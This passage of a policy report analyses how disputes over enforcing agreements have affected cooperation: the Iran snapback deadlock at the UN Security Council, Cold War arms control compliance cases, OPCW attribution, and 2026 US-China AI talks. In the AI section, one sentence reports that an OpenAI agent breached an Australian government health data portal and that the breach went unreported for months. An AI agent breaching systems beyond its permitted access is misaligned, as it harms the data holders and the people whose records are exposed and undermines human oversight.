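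The UN Security Council fills the chairs of its sanctions committees and working groups from a single list, which members negotiate as a package. Russia and China would not accept a list for 2026 that included the Iran committee, and Western members insisted on including it, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). As a result, none of the committees had an agreed chair, including those on Haiti, Libya, South Sudan and Yemen. By the summer, this was the longest such gap since the Council began recording the appointments in 1979.

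The Council's monthly presidents stood in for the missing chairs but carried out only urgent tasks. Committees could no longer hear from their own experts between formal reports. The working group on children in armed conflict, already behind after a delay in 2025, had seven country reports waiting for conclusions. Another working group could not meet to prepare the Council's annual consultation with the African Union. In the *Joint press stakeout on subsidiary bodies by the elected members*, published by the Latvian Foreign Ministry, the Council's elected members and those due to join in 2027 said the delay had made the Council less effective.

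None of this work concerns Iran, so the failure to agree on chairs is the clearest case so far of a dispute harming unrelated business in the same institution. Some delay would probably have happened anyway. In 2025, before anyone triggered snapback, the Council took until 29 May to agree on its chairs. The first obstacle to the 2026 list also came from the United States, which did not want Colombia to chair the Haiti committee. Colombia gave way in December 2025, and several members then expected an agreement in January. Disagreement over the Iran committee blocked the list from then on, so the snapback dispute probably accounts for most of the later delay.

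The Western members could also have ended the deadlock by leaving Iran off the list. Pakistan suggested this in March 2026, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. Colombia then proposed a compromise in which the Iran committee would appoint its own chair and the Council would publish the rest of the list separately. The Western members gave up their demand for a single list, but Russia and China objected because the plan required the Iran committee to meet.

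In *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, Massoud (2026) reports that Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group sees Russia's conduct as retaliation for the return of the sanctions. He may be right, but a government that wanted to punish the West would have reason to delay the appointment of the other committees' chairs whatever happened to the Iran committee, yet Russia and China objected only to the Iran committee. When China held the Council's presidency in May, it briefed members on the sanctions against North Korea but declined to circulate the Iran committee's report. Their conduct looks more like a refusal to do anything that would recognise the Iran committee, even if that holds up the other committees.

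### The vetoes and what came next

Russia and China also objected to the Council's meetings on Iran. In 2026, they forced three procedural votes on whether to hold the meetings and lost each by the same margin. In June, Liberia proposed that UN officials report on Iran until the committee could, but the deadlock continued.

| Date | What the Council voted on | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
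|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Continuing sanctions relief | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed, so sanctions returned |
| 26 September 2025 | Extending Resolution 2231 for six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed |
| March 2026 | Holding a meeting on Iran | 11 | 2 | 2 | Meeting held |
| June 2026 | Holding a meeting on Iran | 11 | 2 | 2 | Meeting held |
| 10 September 2026 | Holding a meeting on Iran | 11 | 2 | 2 | Meeting held |
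| 17 September 2026 | Renewing the panel of experts | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |

The panel of experts was easier to stop than the committee because the panel's mandate lasted only a year. The committee has no fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*, so it still formally exists. At the vote on 17 September, China's ambassador called American attacks on Iran the root of the crisis and said the Council had finished considering Iran's nuclear programme, according to Mehr News Agency's *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*.

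Two weeks later, the American ambassador told the General Assembly that his government would set up a monitoring body outside the Council, The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports. He did not explain how it would work, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. The United States and ten other countries had already formed a similar body to replace the work of the UN panel on North Korea, which Russia ended in 2024. Such a body can publish evidence without Russia's permission, but it has no UN mandate, and its members all come from one side of the dispute.

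The two sides still disagree about whether the UN may report on Resolution 2231. On 2 December 2026, Iran rejected the Secretary-General's latest report, saying he had no mandate to produce it, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*.

### Inspectors lose access

Iran's cooperation with inspectors worsened in two stages, first after the strikes of June 2025 and again after snapback. After the strikes, Iran kept inspectors away from the damaged sites and passed a law restricting cooperation with the IAEA. On 9 September, during the 30-day snapback countdown, it signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections might resume. The Europeans considered it inadequate because it set no deadlines and nobody could check before the countdown ended whether Iran was carrying it out. After the sanctions returned, Iran said the agreement no longer applied,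 and it formally ended it in November, when the IAEA's board demanded information about Iran's uranium.

The threat of snapback may therefore have led Iran to sign the Cairo agreement, but carrying it out gave Iran a reason to abandon the deal. It is unclear whether the agreement would have restored real access for inspectors, since Iran had reserved decisions on inspections for its own Supreme National Security Council. In July 2026 the IAEA said it could no longer fully monitor the programme. Its last figure for Iran's most highly enriched uranium, from before the June 2025 strikes, was 440.9 kilograms (The Siasat Daily, *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions*). In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council, with Russia and China voting against (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security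 Council*).

Iran had also threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty if the sanctions returned, but in June 2026 the IAEA still listed it as a member. Any wider damage is hard to judge from the treaty's review conferences, because they had deadlocked before the sanctions returned. The 2015 conference ended without an agreed document because of a dispute over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and the 2022 conference did so because of a dispute over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant. A deadlock at the 2026 conference could therefore have had causes other than the return of sanctions.

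### Would Russia and China have done this anyway?

The timing suggests that the dispute did some damage. The Iran committee became the obstacle to appointing chairs around the start of 2026, before the American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February. The war therefore cannot have caused that deadlock, though it made a settlement harder. The September vetoes are more difficult to interpret because the war was still going on.

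The strikes of June 2025 came before snapback, and Russia and China, both permanent members of the Security Council, condemned them as illegal. The two countries may have fought the European notification harder because of the strikes, in which case the strikes caused some of the damage attributed to snapback. That damage would still be evidence that disputed enforcement harms cooperation if the strikes count as enforcement. They targeted Iran's nuclear programme, but Washington justified them as self-defence and did not claim a UN mandate.

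Russia emphasised Libya only intermittently in the Syria debates, but its explanation on Iran has hardly changed. Since August 2025, Russia and China have said in letters, procedural debates and explanations of their vetoes that snapback was void. This consistency is a reason to take the objection seriously, though the same legal argument would also be useful to a government with something to hide.

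Pakistan is the most informative of the other critics because it disliked snapback but evidently did not obstruct everything connected with it. After supporting sanctions relief, it abstained on the panel, and it also wanted to stop the dispute from holding up the other chairs.

Russia has reasons beyond the drones that Britain mentioned to keep UN experts away from its dealings with Iran. The United States accuses Russia of buying ballistic missiles from Iran and supplying attack helicopters in January 2026, according to VOA, the American government's broadcaster. The American ambassador added fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in October. These accusations come from a party to the dispute, but if they are true, the old resolutions would make the deals illegal. China's interest is trade, because it buys most of the oil Iran exports. The UN sanctions do not ban oil sales, but a panel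 could have named Chinese companies that helped Iran obtain forbidden goods.

Russia vetoed the North Korea panel in 2024, well before snapback, even though nobody disputed that the sanctions on North Korea were in force. Kenyon (2026) notes in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* that the North Korea panel's last report had documented several Russian violations of those sanctions. Russia would therefore probably have vetoed the Iran panel in 2026 even if it had accepted snapback as lawful.

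China abstained in the vote on the North Korea panel, although North Korea is its ally, but vetoed the Iran panel. The dispute over the sanctions' legal status is an obvious possible reason, since it arose only in the Iran case. The war is another. China's change of vote is thus better evidence than Russia's veto that the dispute had an effect. But the Iran vote concerned the same sanctions that China regards as void, so it shows only that China acted on its stated view.

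### Votes on other subjects

Russia and China's votes on Haiti three days after the sanctions returned gave no sign that the dispute had turned them against Western-backed mandates in general. On 30 September 2025, they abstained on an American-backed plan to replace the Kenyan-led police mission there with a larger force to fight gangs, allowing the Council to approve it. They had also abstained when the Council authorised the original mission in October 2023.

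On 17 November the Council adopted Resolution 2803 on Gaza, which gave the United States far more than the Haiti resolution had. It endorsed Trump's plan, gave a transitional role to a Board of Peace chaired by Trump, and authorised an international force to use "all necessary measures". Thirteen members voted in favour, and Russia and China abstained. Russia did so even though it had circulated a rival draft and complained that the text gave the United States too much freedom to act. Russia and China both cited support for the plan from Palestinian and Arab governments, much as China had done over Libya in 2011.

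The Gaza mandate has limits that the Libya mandate lacked. It expires at the end of 2027 unless the Council acts, and the Board of Peace must report to the Council every six months. Still, Russia and China let Washington lead a new enforcement mission seven weeks after they rejected the renewed sanctions on Iran, which Washington strongly supported. They had reasons to do so that were unrelated to Iran. They would have been blamed if they had vetoed the resolution and the ceasefire had collapsed, and the resolution did not require them to contribute anything.

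Russia and China also let panels of experts continue elsewhere. The Council unanimously renewed the Sudan sanctions and their panel on 12 September 2025, during the snapback countdown, according to Security Council Report's *October 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). In November, Russia and China abstained on renewing the Yemen sanctions and panel, although that panel's reports had repeatedly traced weapons to Iran. A year after the Sudan renewal, the Council extended those sanctions for a month while members negotiated over whether to expand them, the United Nations reported. The United States says that Russia and China have delayed or refused appointments to the panels on Yemen and the Central African Republic, so a vote to keep a panel does not guarantee that it can work.

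Abstentions may also hide some loss of goodwill. In November 2025 Russia, China and Pakistan abstained on renewing the peacekeeping force in Abyei, a region that Sudan and South Sudan both claim, according to Security Council Report's *December 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The text made the force's future depend on benchmarks, which is a more likely reason for the abstentions than the dispute over Iran. A month later the Council unanimously adopted a resolution on young people and peace (Security Council Report, *Status Update since our December Forecast*, 2026), but such resolutions require little of anyone.

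Three days after the sanctions on Iran returned, Russia and China let the new force in Haiti go ahead. That decision needed only its own vote. But the dispute over Iran left the committee that oversees sanctions on Haiti's gangs without a chair, because its chair was on the same list as the Iran committee's. The dispute seems to have disrupted other Council business mainly where procedure tied that business to Iran. There is much less sign that Russia and China had become unwilling to cooperate in general.

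## Do accusations of cheating end arms control?

The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow gave no outside body the power to judge or punish a breach. Each government gathered its own evidence, decided whether the other was cheating, and chose how to respond. A government that did not want to respond by building more weapons could leave the treaty or refuse to sign the next one. In arms control, refusing a later agreement can therefore be the penalty for a breach, not just a side effect of the penalty.

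### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 the United States detected a large radar the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted both countries' defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. A radar in the interior could track missiles passing overhead and guide interceptors towards them, so it might become part of the nationwide defence that the treaty banned. The Krasnoyarsk radar was deep inland and faced across Soviet territory.

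The Soviet government said that the radar tracked objects in space, which the treaty allowed. But Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control for the Communist Party leadership, conceded in a December 1986 note that the radar contradicted the treaty because it faced inwards. George Washington University has published the note.

The violation had little military importance. *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) explains that the radar was unsuitable for guiding interceptors. The accusation was also convenient for Ronald Reagan. He had just announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to defend the whole United States against missiles, which was itself incompatible with the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union therefore had some reason to doubt his motives, even though the accusation was true.

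The ABM Treaty provided for a Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet representatives met in Geneva to discuss suspected violations and ambiguous situations. Neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent, so a government could explain or stop a suspicious activity without publicly backing down. In 1975, for example, American officials complained that the Soviet Union was using an air-defence radar in missile tests, and the activity soon stopped. According to *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), most early complaints concerned ambiguities in the treaty, which the two sides resolved by agreeing on definitions.

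The commission did not settle the Krasnoyarsk dispute so easily. The American representative, General Richard Ellis, asked the Soviet Union to halt construction. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, called the charge "groundless", according to a press report of the time, *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. In January 1984 Reagan made the accusation in a report to Congress on Soviet non-compliance, which also covered issues such as encrypted data from missile tests. His administration published more such reports in the following years.

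Everard argues in *Arms Control Discourse* that public allegations made it harder for the commission to resolve disputes. Some of Reagan's officials did not want it to try. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reports that Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, said the commission was for ambiguities, whereas "The problem is violations". He had a point about Krasnoyarsk, because the violation was the radar's inland location, which no new definition could have changed.

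But publicity also helped. In 1987 the Soviet Union let three members of Congress visit the site. They largely agreed that the radar was no use for missile defence, but they found that its position and direction conflicted with the treaty. They also doubted that it would be much good at tracking objects in space, which Soviet representatives later had to concede in the commission. The Soviet representatives also complained about new American radars in Greenland and Britain. Podvig and Woolf think this complaint had some technical merit, but the Soviet Union never managed to trade it against the American complaint.

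### Why the Soviet Union gave way

American officials considered declaring the radar a material breach, a violation serious enough to justify suspending or ending a treaty under international law. A National Security Council paper in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1* discusses whether the grounds were sufficient. The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty and kept demanding that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar. It refused offers to freeze construction or convert the radar to another use.

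American officials also told Moscow that they could conclude no future agreement on strategic weapons unless it corrected the violation, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, published on the website of Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official. The threat worked because the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted that agreement. Moscow also wanted to save the ABM Treaty. One internal Soviet paper, also published by George Washington University, suggested dismantling the radar's equipment as a last resort if both sides agreed not to withdraw from the treaty for ten years. Stefanovich (2020) writes in *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes* that one of the main reasons for the Soviet decision was the wish to keep the United States in the treaty and so hold back Reagan's missile defences.

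In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without getting the ten-year promise. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, then told the Soviet parliament that the radar had been "an open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

### Two treaties with more inspection

The accusations helped end one agreement. In 1986 Reagan stopped observing the limits of SALT II, an unratified 1979 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, and cited Soviet violations as a reason. Yet in December 1987, while the radar was still standing, he and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed every one. In July 1991 the two countries signed START, which cut the warheads on their long-range missiles and bombers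 by nearly half.

The INF Treaty and START provided for far more verification than earlier treaties, which had relied mainly on satellites and other remote sensors. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could visit the bases, storage centres and repair plants where the banned missiles had been. Each side also kept inspectors permanently outside one missile factory in the other's country. START added a dozen types of inspection and largely prohibited encrypting data from missile tests, one of the practices Reagan had complained about. The United States had responded to suspected Soviet cheating by asking for better evidence, and this time the Soviet Union agreed to provide it.

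The thaw in relations under Gorbachev deserves much of the credit for the treaties. Podvig and Woolf report that most experts regard the treaties as a result of better relations rather than a cause. They also think that American firmness over Krasnoyarsk probably helped persuade the Senate to approve both treaties. A dispute can therefore make a later agreement easier to ratify if the accused government gives way.

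### Three inspections or seven?

Earlier Soviet leaders had been much less willing to let inspectors in. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev, who suspected that inspectors would spy, offered three inspections a year, while Washington was asking for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, rather than the results of technical calculations.

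The two sides might have compromised on five, but they also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. American opponents of a ban also objected that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how practical it would be. Daley notes that opponents chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest and treated any remaining possibility of it as enough reason to reject a ban.

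Fear that inspections would be abused narrowed the 1963 test ban treaty but did not prevent it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where a ban would have required inspectors. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop the development of new weapons, and the two countries went on to conduct more than a thousand underground tests between them. A treaty banning all tests followed only in 1996, after an international group of scientists had spent two decades developing and trying out ways to monitor one. It has never entered into force.

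Some Americans shared the Soviet fear of inspections. During the INF negotiations, the United States demanded the right to inspect any suspicious site. When Soviet negotiators signaled that they might agree, American intelligence agencies and weapons manufacturers worried about Soviet inspectors in their own buildings, and the United States settled for inspections at an agreed list of sites.

### A violation that nobody alleged

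START also survived a Russian missile test that could easily have caused a serious dispute. The treaty prohibited adding warheads to existing types of missile, and any new type had to differ substantially from the old ones. In 2007 Russia tested the RS-24, which was essentially its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads. According to Podvig and Woolf, this would normally have counted as a violation, and a militarily important one, because it allowed Russia to deploy hundreds of warheads that it could not have deployed otherwise.

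The American government apparently decided not to make an issue of it. Inspectors had no visible way to distinguish the two missiles, so the treaty's consultative commission agreed that Russia would mark the RS-24's launcher with paint and attach a red box to the front of the missile's container.

Russia's older missiles were wearing out, and it was determined to keep up its number of warheads. The United States may have judged that an accusation would put the treaty at risk without stopping the missile. It did not pursue the 2007 breach, which was more significant than the one it had pursued for six years in the 1980s. The seriousness of a violation is evidently a poor guide to how much damage the dispute over it will do.

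### How the INF Treaty ended

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of developing a cruise missile that broke the INF Treaty. The treaty allowed both countries to use a fixed launcher on land for long-range tests of missiles designed to be launched from ships or aircraft, but neither could then put the same missile on a mobile launcher. According to Podvig and Woolf, American officials believed that Russia had done this with the 9M729 missile. Russia apparently replied that it had tested a different missile at long range.

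Agreeing on the facts would have required evidence that the two missiles were the same. The United States seems to have had convincing evidence, which it shared with some NATO allies but never with Russia. It did not name the missile until late 2017 or publicly explain what Russia had done wrong until November 2018. Protecting intelligence sources would be an understandable reason for this secrecy, but the secrecy let Russia say it did not know what it was supposed to correct.

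The treaty provided little help because its inspections had ended in 2001 and the commission for handling complaints did not meet to discuss the missile until late 2016. The Obama administration wanted diplomacy, but apparently only after Russia had admitted the violation. Russia made its own accusations, the most serious of which concerned land-based launchers in Europe for American missile-defence interceptors. The US Navy used the same kind of launcher to fire cruise missiles, so Russia argued that the land-based launchers could fire them too.

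The United States gave formal notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. Two weeks later, the United States fired a cruise missile from a land-based launcher of this kind. The Pentagon said the launcher was not the version it had installed in Europe, so the test did not prove Russia's accusation. It does suggest the complaint was not absurd.

Neither the United States nor Russia was strongly committed to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty before the United States withdrew. Russia had complained for years that its neighbours could build missiles the treaty banned it from having. Donald Trump cited China's freedom to build the same missiles as another reason to leave. Accusing Russia of cheating gave the United States a legal justification and attracted support from its allies. The accusation probably made withdrawal easier, but a president worried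 about Chinese missiles might have left anyway.

### What ended New START?

The ABM Treaty ended mainly because of missile defence, not accusations of cheating. George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 because he wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran, and he did not accuse Russia of breaking it. Russia then abandoned START II, which was signed in 1993 but never entered into force. Yet Bush and Vladimir Putin also signed a short treaty on nuclear reductions in 2002, and in 2010 their successors signed New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads.

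In February 2021, eighteen months after the INF Treaty ended, the United States and Russia extended New START by five years, the only extension it permitted. This is good evidence against spillover from the INF dispute, since each side accepted binding limits on nuclear weapons in a treaty with a country it accused of cheating. Joe Biden had become president two weeks earlier, and his predecessor had been holding out for different terms. It helped that the government that made the accusations had left office, as Brewster's argument about reputation would suggest.

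Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The United States and Russia had previously conducted eighteen a year, according to *Nukes Without Limits*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. Putin said that Western countries had helped Ukraine attack the bases of Russia's nuclear bombers and now expected to inspect them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* describes the suspension as an attempt to discourage American aid to Ukraine.

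Downs and Jones's test does not distinguish between these explanations, because a government would keep inspectors out whether it feared spying or wanted to punish Washington, which valued the inspections. The war was the cause in both cases. The United States had found Russia in breach of New START a month before the suspension, but mainly because Russia was refusing inspections, so that dispute was also largely a result of the war. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that Russia continued to observe the limits on warheads.

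In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Trump said this "sounds like a good idea to me", but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump then called it "badly negotiated" and said it was "being grossly violated", DW (2026) reported. The next day his under secretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, gave a different reason, saying that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate" when the United States faced several, according to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (2026).

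DiNanno's objection would apply even if Russia had complied perfectly, so China's growing forces explain the American refusal better than Russian violations do. The violations may have made the treaty harder to defend in Washington. But if Trump had been concerned mainly with cheating, he would have asked for inspections in return for the extra year, as Reagan's officials did in the 1980s, and there is no sign that he did.

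### Where nuclear talks stand

No treaty now limits American or Russian nuclear forces. In June 2026 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said a full dialogue on strategic weapons would require, among other things, a change in American policy towards Russia, according to Российская газета's *Рябков* (2026).

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping held their countries' first three-way summit, in Shenzhen. Their declaration promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but sets no limits, timetable or inspections, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a channel for communicating in a crisis. The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China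 as well. But he thought further meetings of the three leaders might bring a detailed discussion closer (Коммерсантъ's *Рябков* (2026)).

According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026), China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. For years, China has wanted the other two to make substantial cuts before it accepts any limits, and it does not attribute this position to any enforcement dispute. On enforcement, the three leaders' joint declaration warns the International Criminal Court and similar bodies not to abuse their jurisdiction and stresses the importance of state consent.

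### Who may assign blame for a chemical attack?

In nuclear arms control, each side judges compliance for itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, gives its 193 members an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its inspectors had verified the removal of Syria's declared chemical weapons by 2014, but they had no mandate to say who was responsible for further attacks, so in August 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW team to do that.

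The team blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks and the armed group Islamic State for others. In October 2017 it concluded that the Syrian government was responsible for the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun that April. The next month Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the extension of the team's mandate, according to *Sanctioning Syria* on the specialist blog The Trench.

Supporters of attribution took the matter to the OPCW, where no member has a veto. At a special conference in June 2018, members voted 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, to have the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (OPCW, 2018), also lets any member ask for help identifying who carried out an attack on its territory.

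In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018), Russia told the conference that the convention gave no part of the OPCW the power to assign blame. Russia argued that members could create that power only by amending the convention, and that attribution was part of the Security Council's exclusive right to coerce states. Russia could have blocked attribution by either route, because a single vote against an amendment defeats it and Russia has a veto in the Council.

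Opponents of the decision had a reasonable legal case. The convention allows the conference to decide any matter within its scope, and already required investigators to report information that might identify a weapon's origin, but naming the culprit goes further than that. India, South Africa and Viet Nam were among the other states that voted against the decision, and they had much less at stake than Russia. Britain had accused Russia of a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury that March, and in April the Netherlands had expelled Russian intelligence officers who, it said, were preparing to hack into the OPCW's networks.

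The dispute soon affected the budget. In October 2018 the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council voted 27 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a draft budget that included money for attribution, according to McLeish's *Chemical weapons*. This was one vote short of the required two-thirds of the whole Council, so the draft failed. It then went to the full membership, which had never voted on a budget before, according to Gulf Times' *Chemical arms body wins more funding*. The members passed it easily and rejected, by 82 votes to 30, a Russian and Chinese proposal to send the plans for attribution to a working group.

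| Date | What OPCW members voted on | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Giving the OPCW power of attribution | 82 | 24 |
| November 2018 | Budget for 2019 | 99 | 27 |
| November 2019 | Budget for 2020 | 106 | 19 |
| November 2023 | Budget for 2024 and 2025 | 98 | 8 |

The 2019 vote counts come from Daily Sabah (2019) and the 2023 counts from FDD's *For Russia, a Year of Setbacks at the OPCW* (2024). FDD, a Washington think tank that favours penalties against Russia, also found that Russia and its partners forced fewer votes over time, even after members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. India and South Africa no longer opposed the budget in 2023. Most of the early critics apparently came to accept attribution, or at least stopped thinking it was worth opposing the budget over.

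Decisions that required consensus were harder to reach. The convention's review conferences, held every five years, ended without an agreed document in 2018 and 2023. *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that members could not agree in 2018 on what to say about attribution and chemical attacks in Syria. *CWC Review Conference Fails to Achieve Consensus* (Arms Control Association) reports that in 2023 Russia and its partners also objected to criticism of Russia's conduct in Ukraine, while the conference chair blamed a lack of time.

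Cooperation continued where Russia wanted it. In November 2019, the day before the budget vote, members agreed by consensus to add Novichok nerve agents, the kind used in Salisbury, to the convention's list of controlled chemicals. They adopted two proposals, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and the other from Russia. This was the first change to the list.

Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council by a single vote in 2023. It has failed to regain it every year since, most recently on 24 November 2026, when it received 46 votes to Poland's 117 and Estonia's 111, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026). The invasion of Ukraine is a more likely reason for these defeats than the old argument about attribution. Russia's envoy complained that one military bloc now held over a third of the seats (TASS's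 *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc — Russian envoy* (2026)). That share is enough to block a decision. Russia is still a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Why some agreements survived

Podvig and Woolf conclude that political commitment to arms control matters more than anything technical. This explanation could fit every case, because we may infer commitment from the result, but some evidence of commitment is independent of the result. Soviet officials were discussing terms for dismantling the radar before they agreed to do it, and Russia was complaining about the INF Treaty years before the United States accused it of a violation. In the 1980s both governments wanted something from the next treaty, but by 2019 neither was offering the other much.

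Agreement about the facts also helped. Anyone could see where the Krasnoyarsk radar stood and which way it faced, so the argument was about what the treaty allowed. The 9M729's range was harder to observe, and without inspections or shared evidence Russia could deny it. But clear evidence was not enough by itself, since the Soviet Union denied the Krasnoyarsk violation for six years.

The accused government also needs a remedy it can accept. Russia could attach a red box to a missile container without confessing to anything, but the Obama administration apparently wanted an admission before discussing a solution. Gorbachev's government admitted its violation only after deciding to dismantle the radar, and Shevardnadze could present the admission as proof of a new honesty in foreign policy.

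The chemical weapons dispute had none of these advantages. The two sides disagreed about the facts and the law, and Russia never accepted the remedy. The OPCW continued to work because a two-thirds majority could pay for the investigations without Russia's agreement, but it could not produce a consensus document at the review conferences. A treaty between two countries cannot have such a majority.

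## Have these disputes stopped governments cooperating on AI?

No treaty yet limits which AI systems the United States or China may build, so there is no mandate for governments to interpret too broadly and no inspectorate for them to underfund. We can only check whether governments that were disputing the enforcement of other agreements still made arrangements on AI. In 2026 China and the United States made several, despite disputes over Iran and over AI itself.

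| Date in 2026 | Dispute | Cooperation on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | The White House had recently accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start a dialogue |
| 8 September | US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of copying American models | |
| 17 September | Russia and China veto the Iran panel | |
| Around 20 September | | First AI discussion, in New York |
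| 26 September | | Dialogue and incident channel announced |
| 16 November | US tightens controls on AI chips and rented computing power | |
| 19 November | | Trump and Xi discuss human control of AI |
| 21 November | | Governments in Geneva agree to develop rules on autonomous weapons |

He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, led the first discussion during trade talks in New York, according to China's state broadcaster, CCTV. Bessent was working on the incident channel with Chinese officials that weekend, Berkowitz reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The vetoes had happened two or three days earlier.

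The May agreement had already set these talks in motion, so their timing alone is weak evidence. But China could have used them to retaliate, because Bessent wanted the channel. It had used such leverage before, restricting rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs, according to CBS News. It does not seem to have done the same with the AI talks. After the September summit, both governments even said that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. China evidently treats Iran's obligations, which it accepts, as separate from the restored sanctions, which it regards as void.

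### Talks, a channel and a spoken understanding

In May Trump and Xi agreed only that their governments would start talking. Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September the two governments agreed to add the incident channel and to use the dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, Xinhua reported. The White House gave the same account, though it called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. Neither government announced any inspections, penalties or limits on AI development.

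The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next round of talks. Neither government appears to have published an account of that meeting by early December, so they may have met quietly or postponed it.

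The state of the channel is just as unclear. In mid-November officials had not said publicly who would staff it, which incidents would count, or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal, and nobody told the Australian government until September, Information Age reported in November 2026. If an American agent breached a Chinese ministry's portal, there is no published rule on whether Washington would have to warn Beijing, or how soon. There is no public sign that either side has used the channel.

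Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, discussed a possible agenda in October after talking to people involved on the Chinese side. It said the two governments should define a "major risk" and settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what to do if one of them fails to report. Agreeing on a response to failures to report would be the first element of enforcement in these talks. Some people in Beijing apparently have not ruled out such consequences, although the commentary is not an official negotiating position.

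The November understanding on military AI is the most ambitious of the three arrangements and the least documented. Bessent told an American broadcaster that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. China's foreign ministry said more generally that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. It mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

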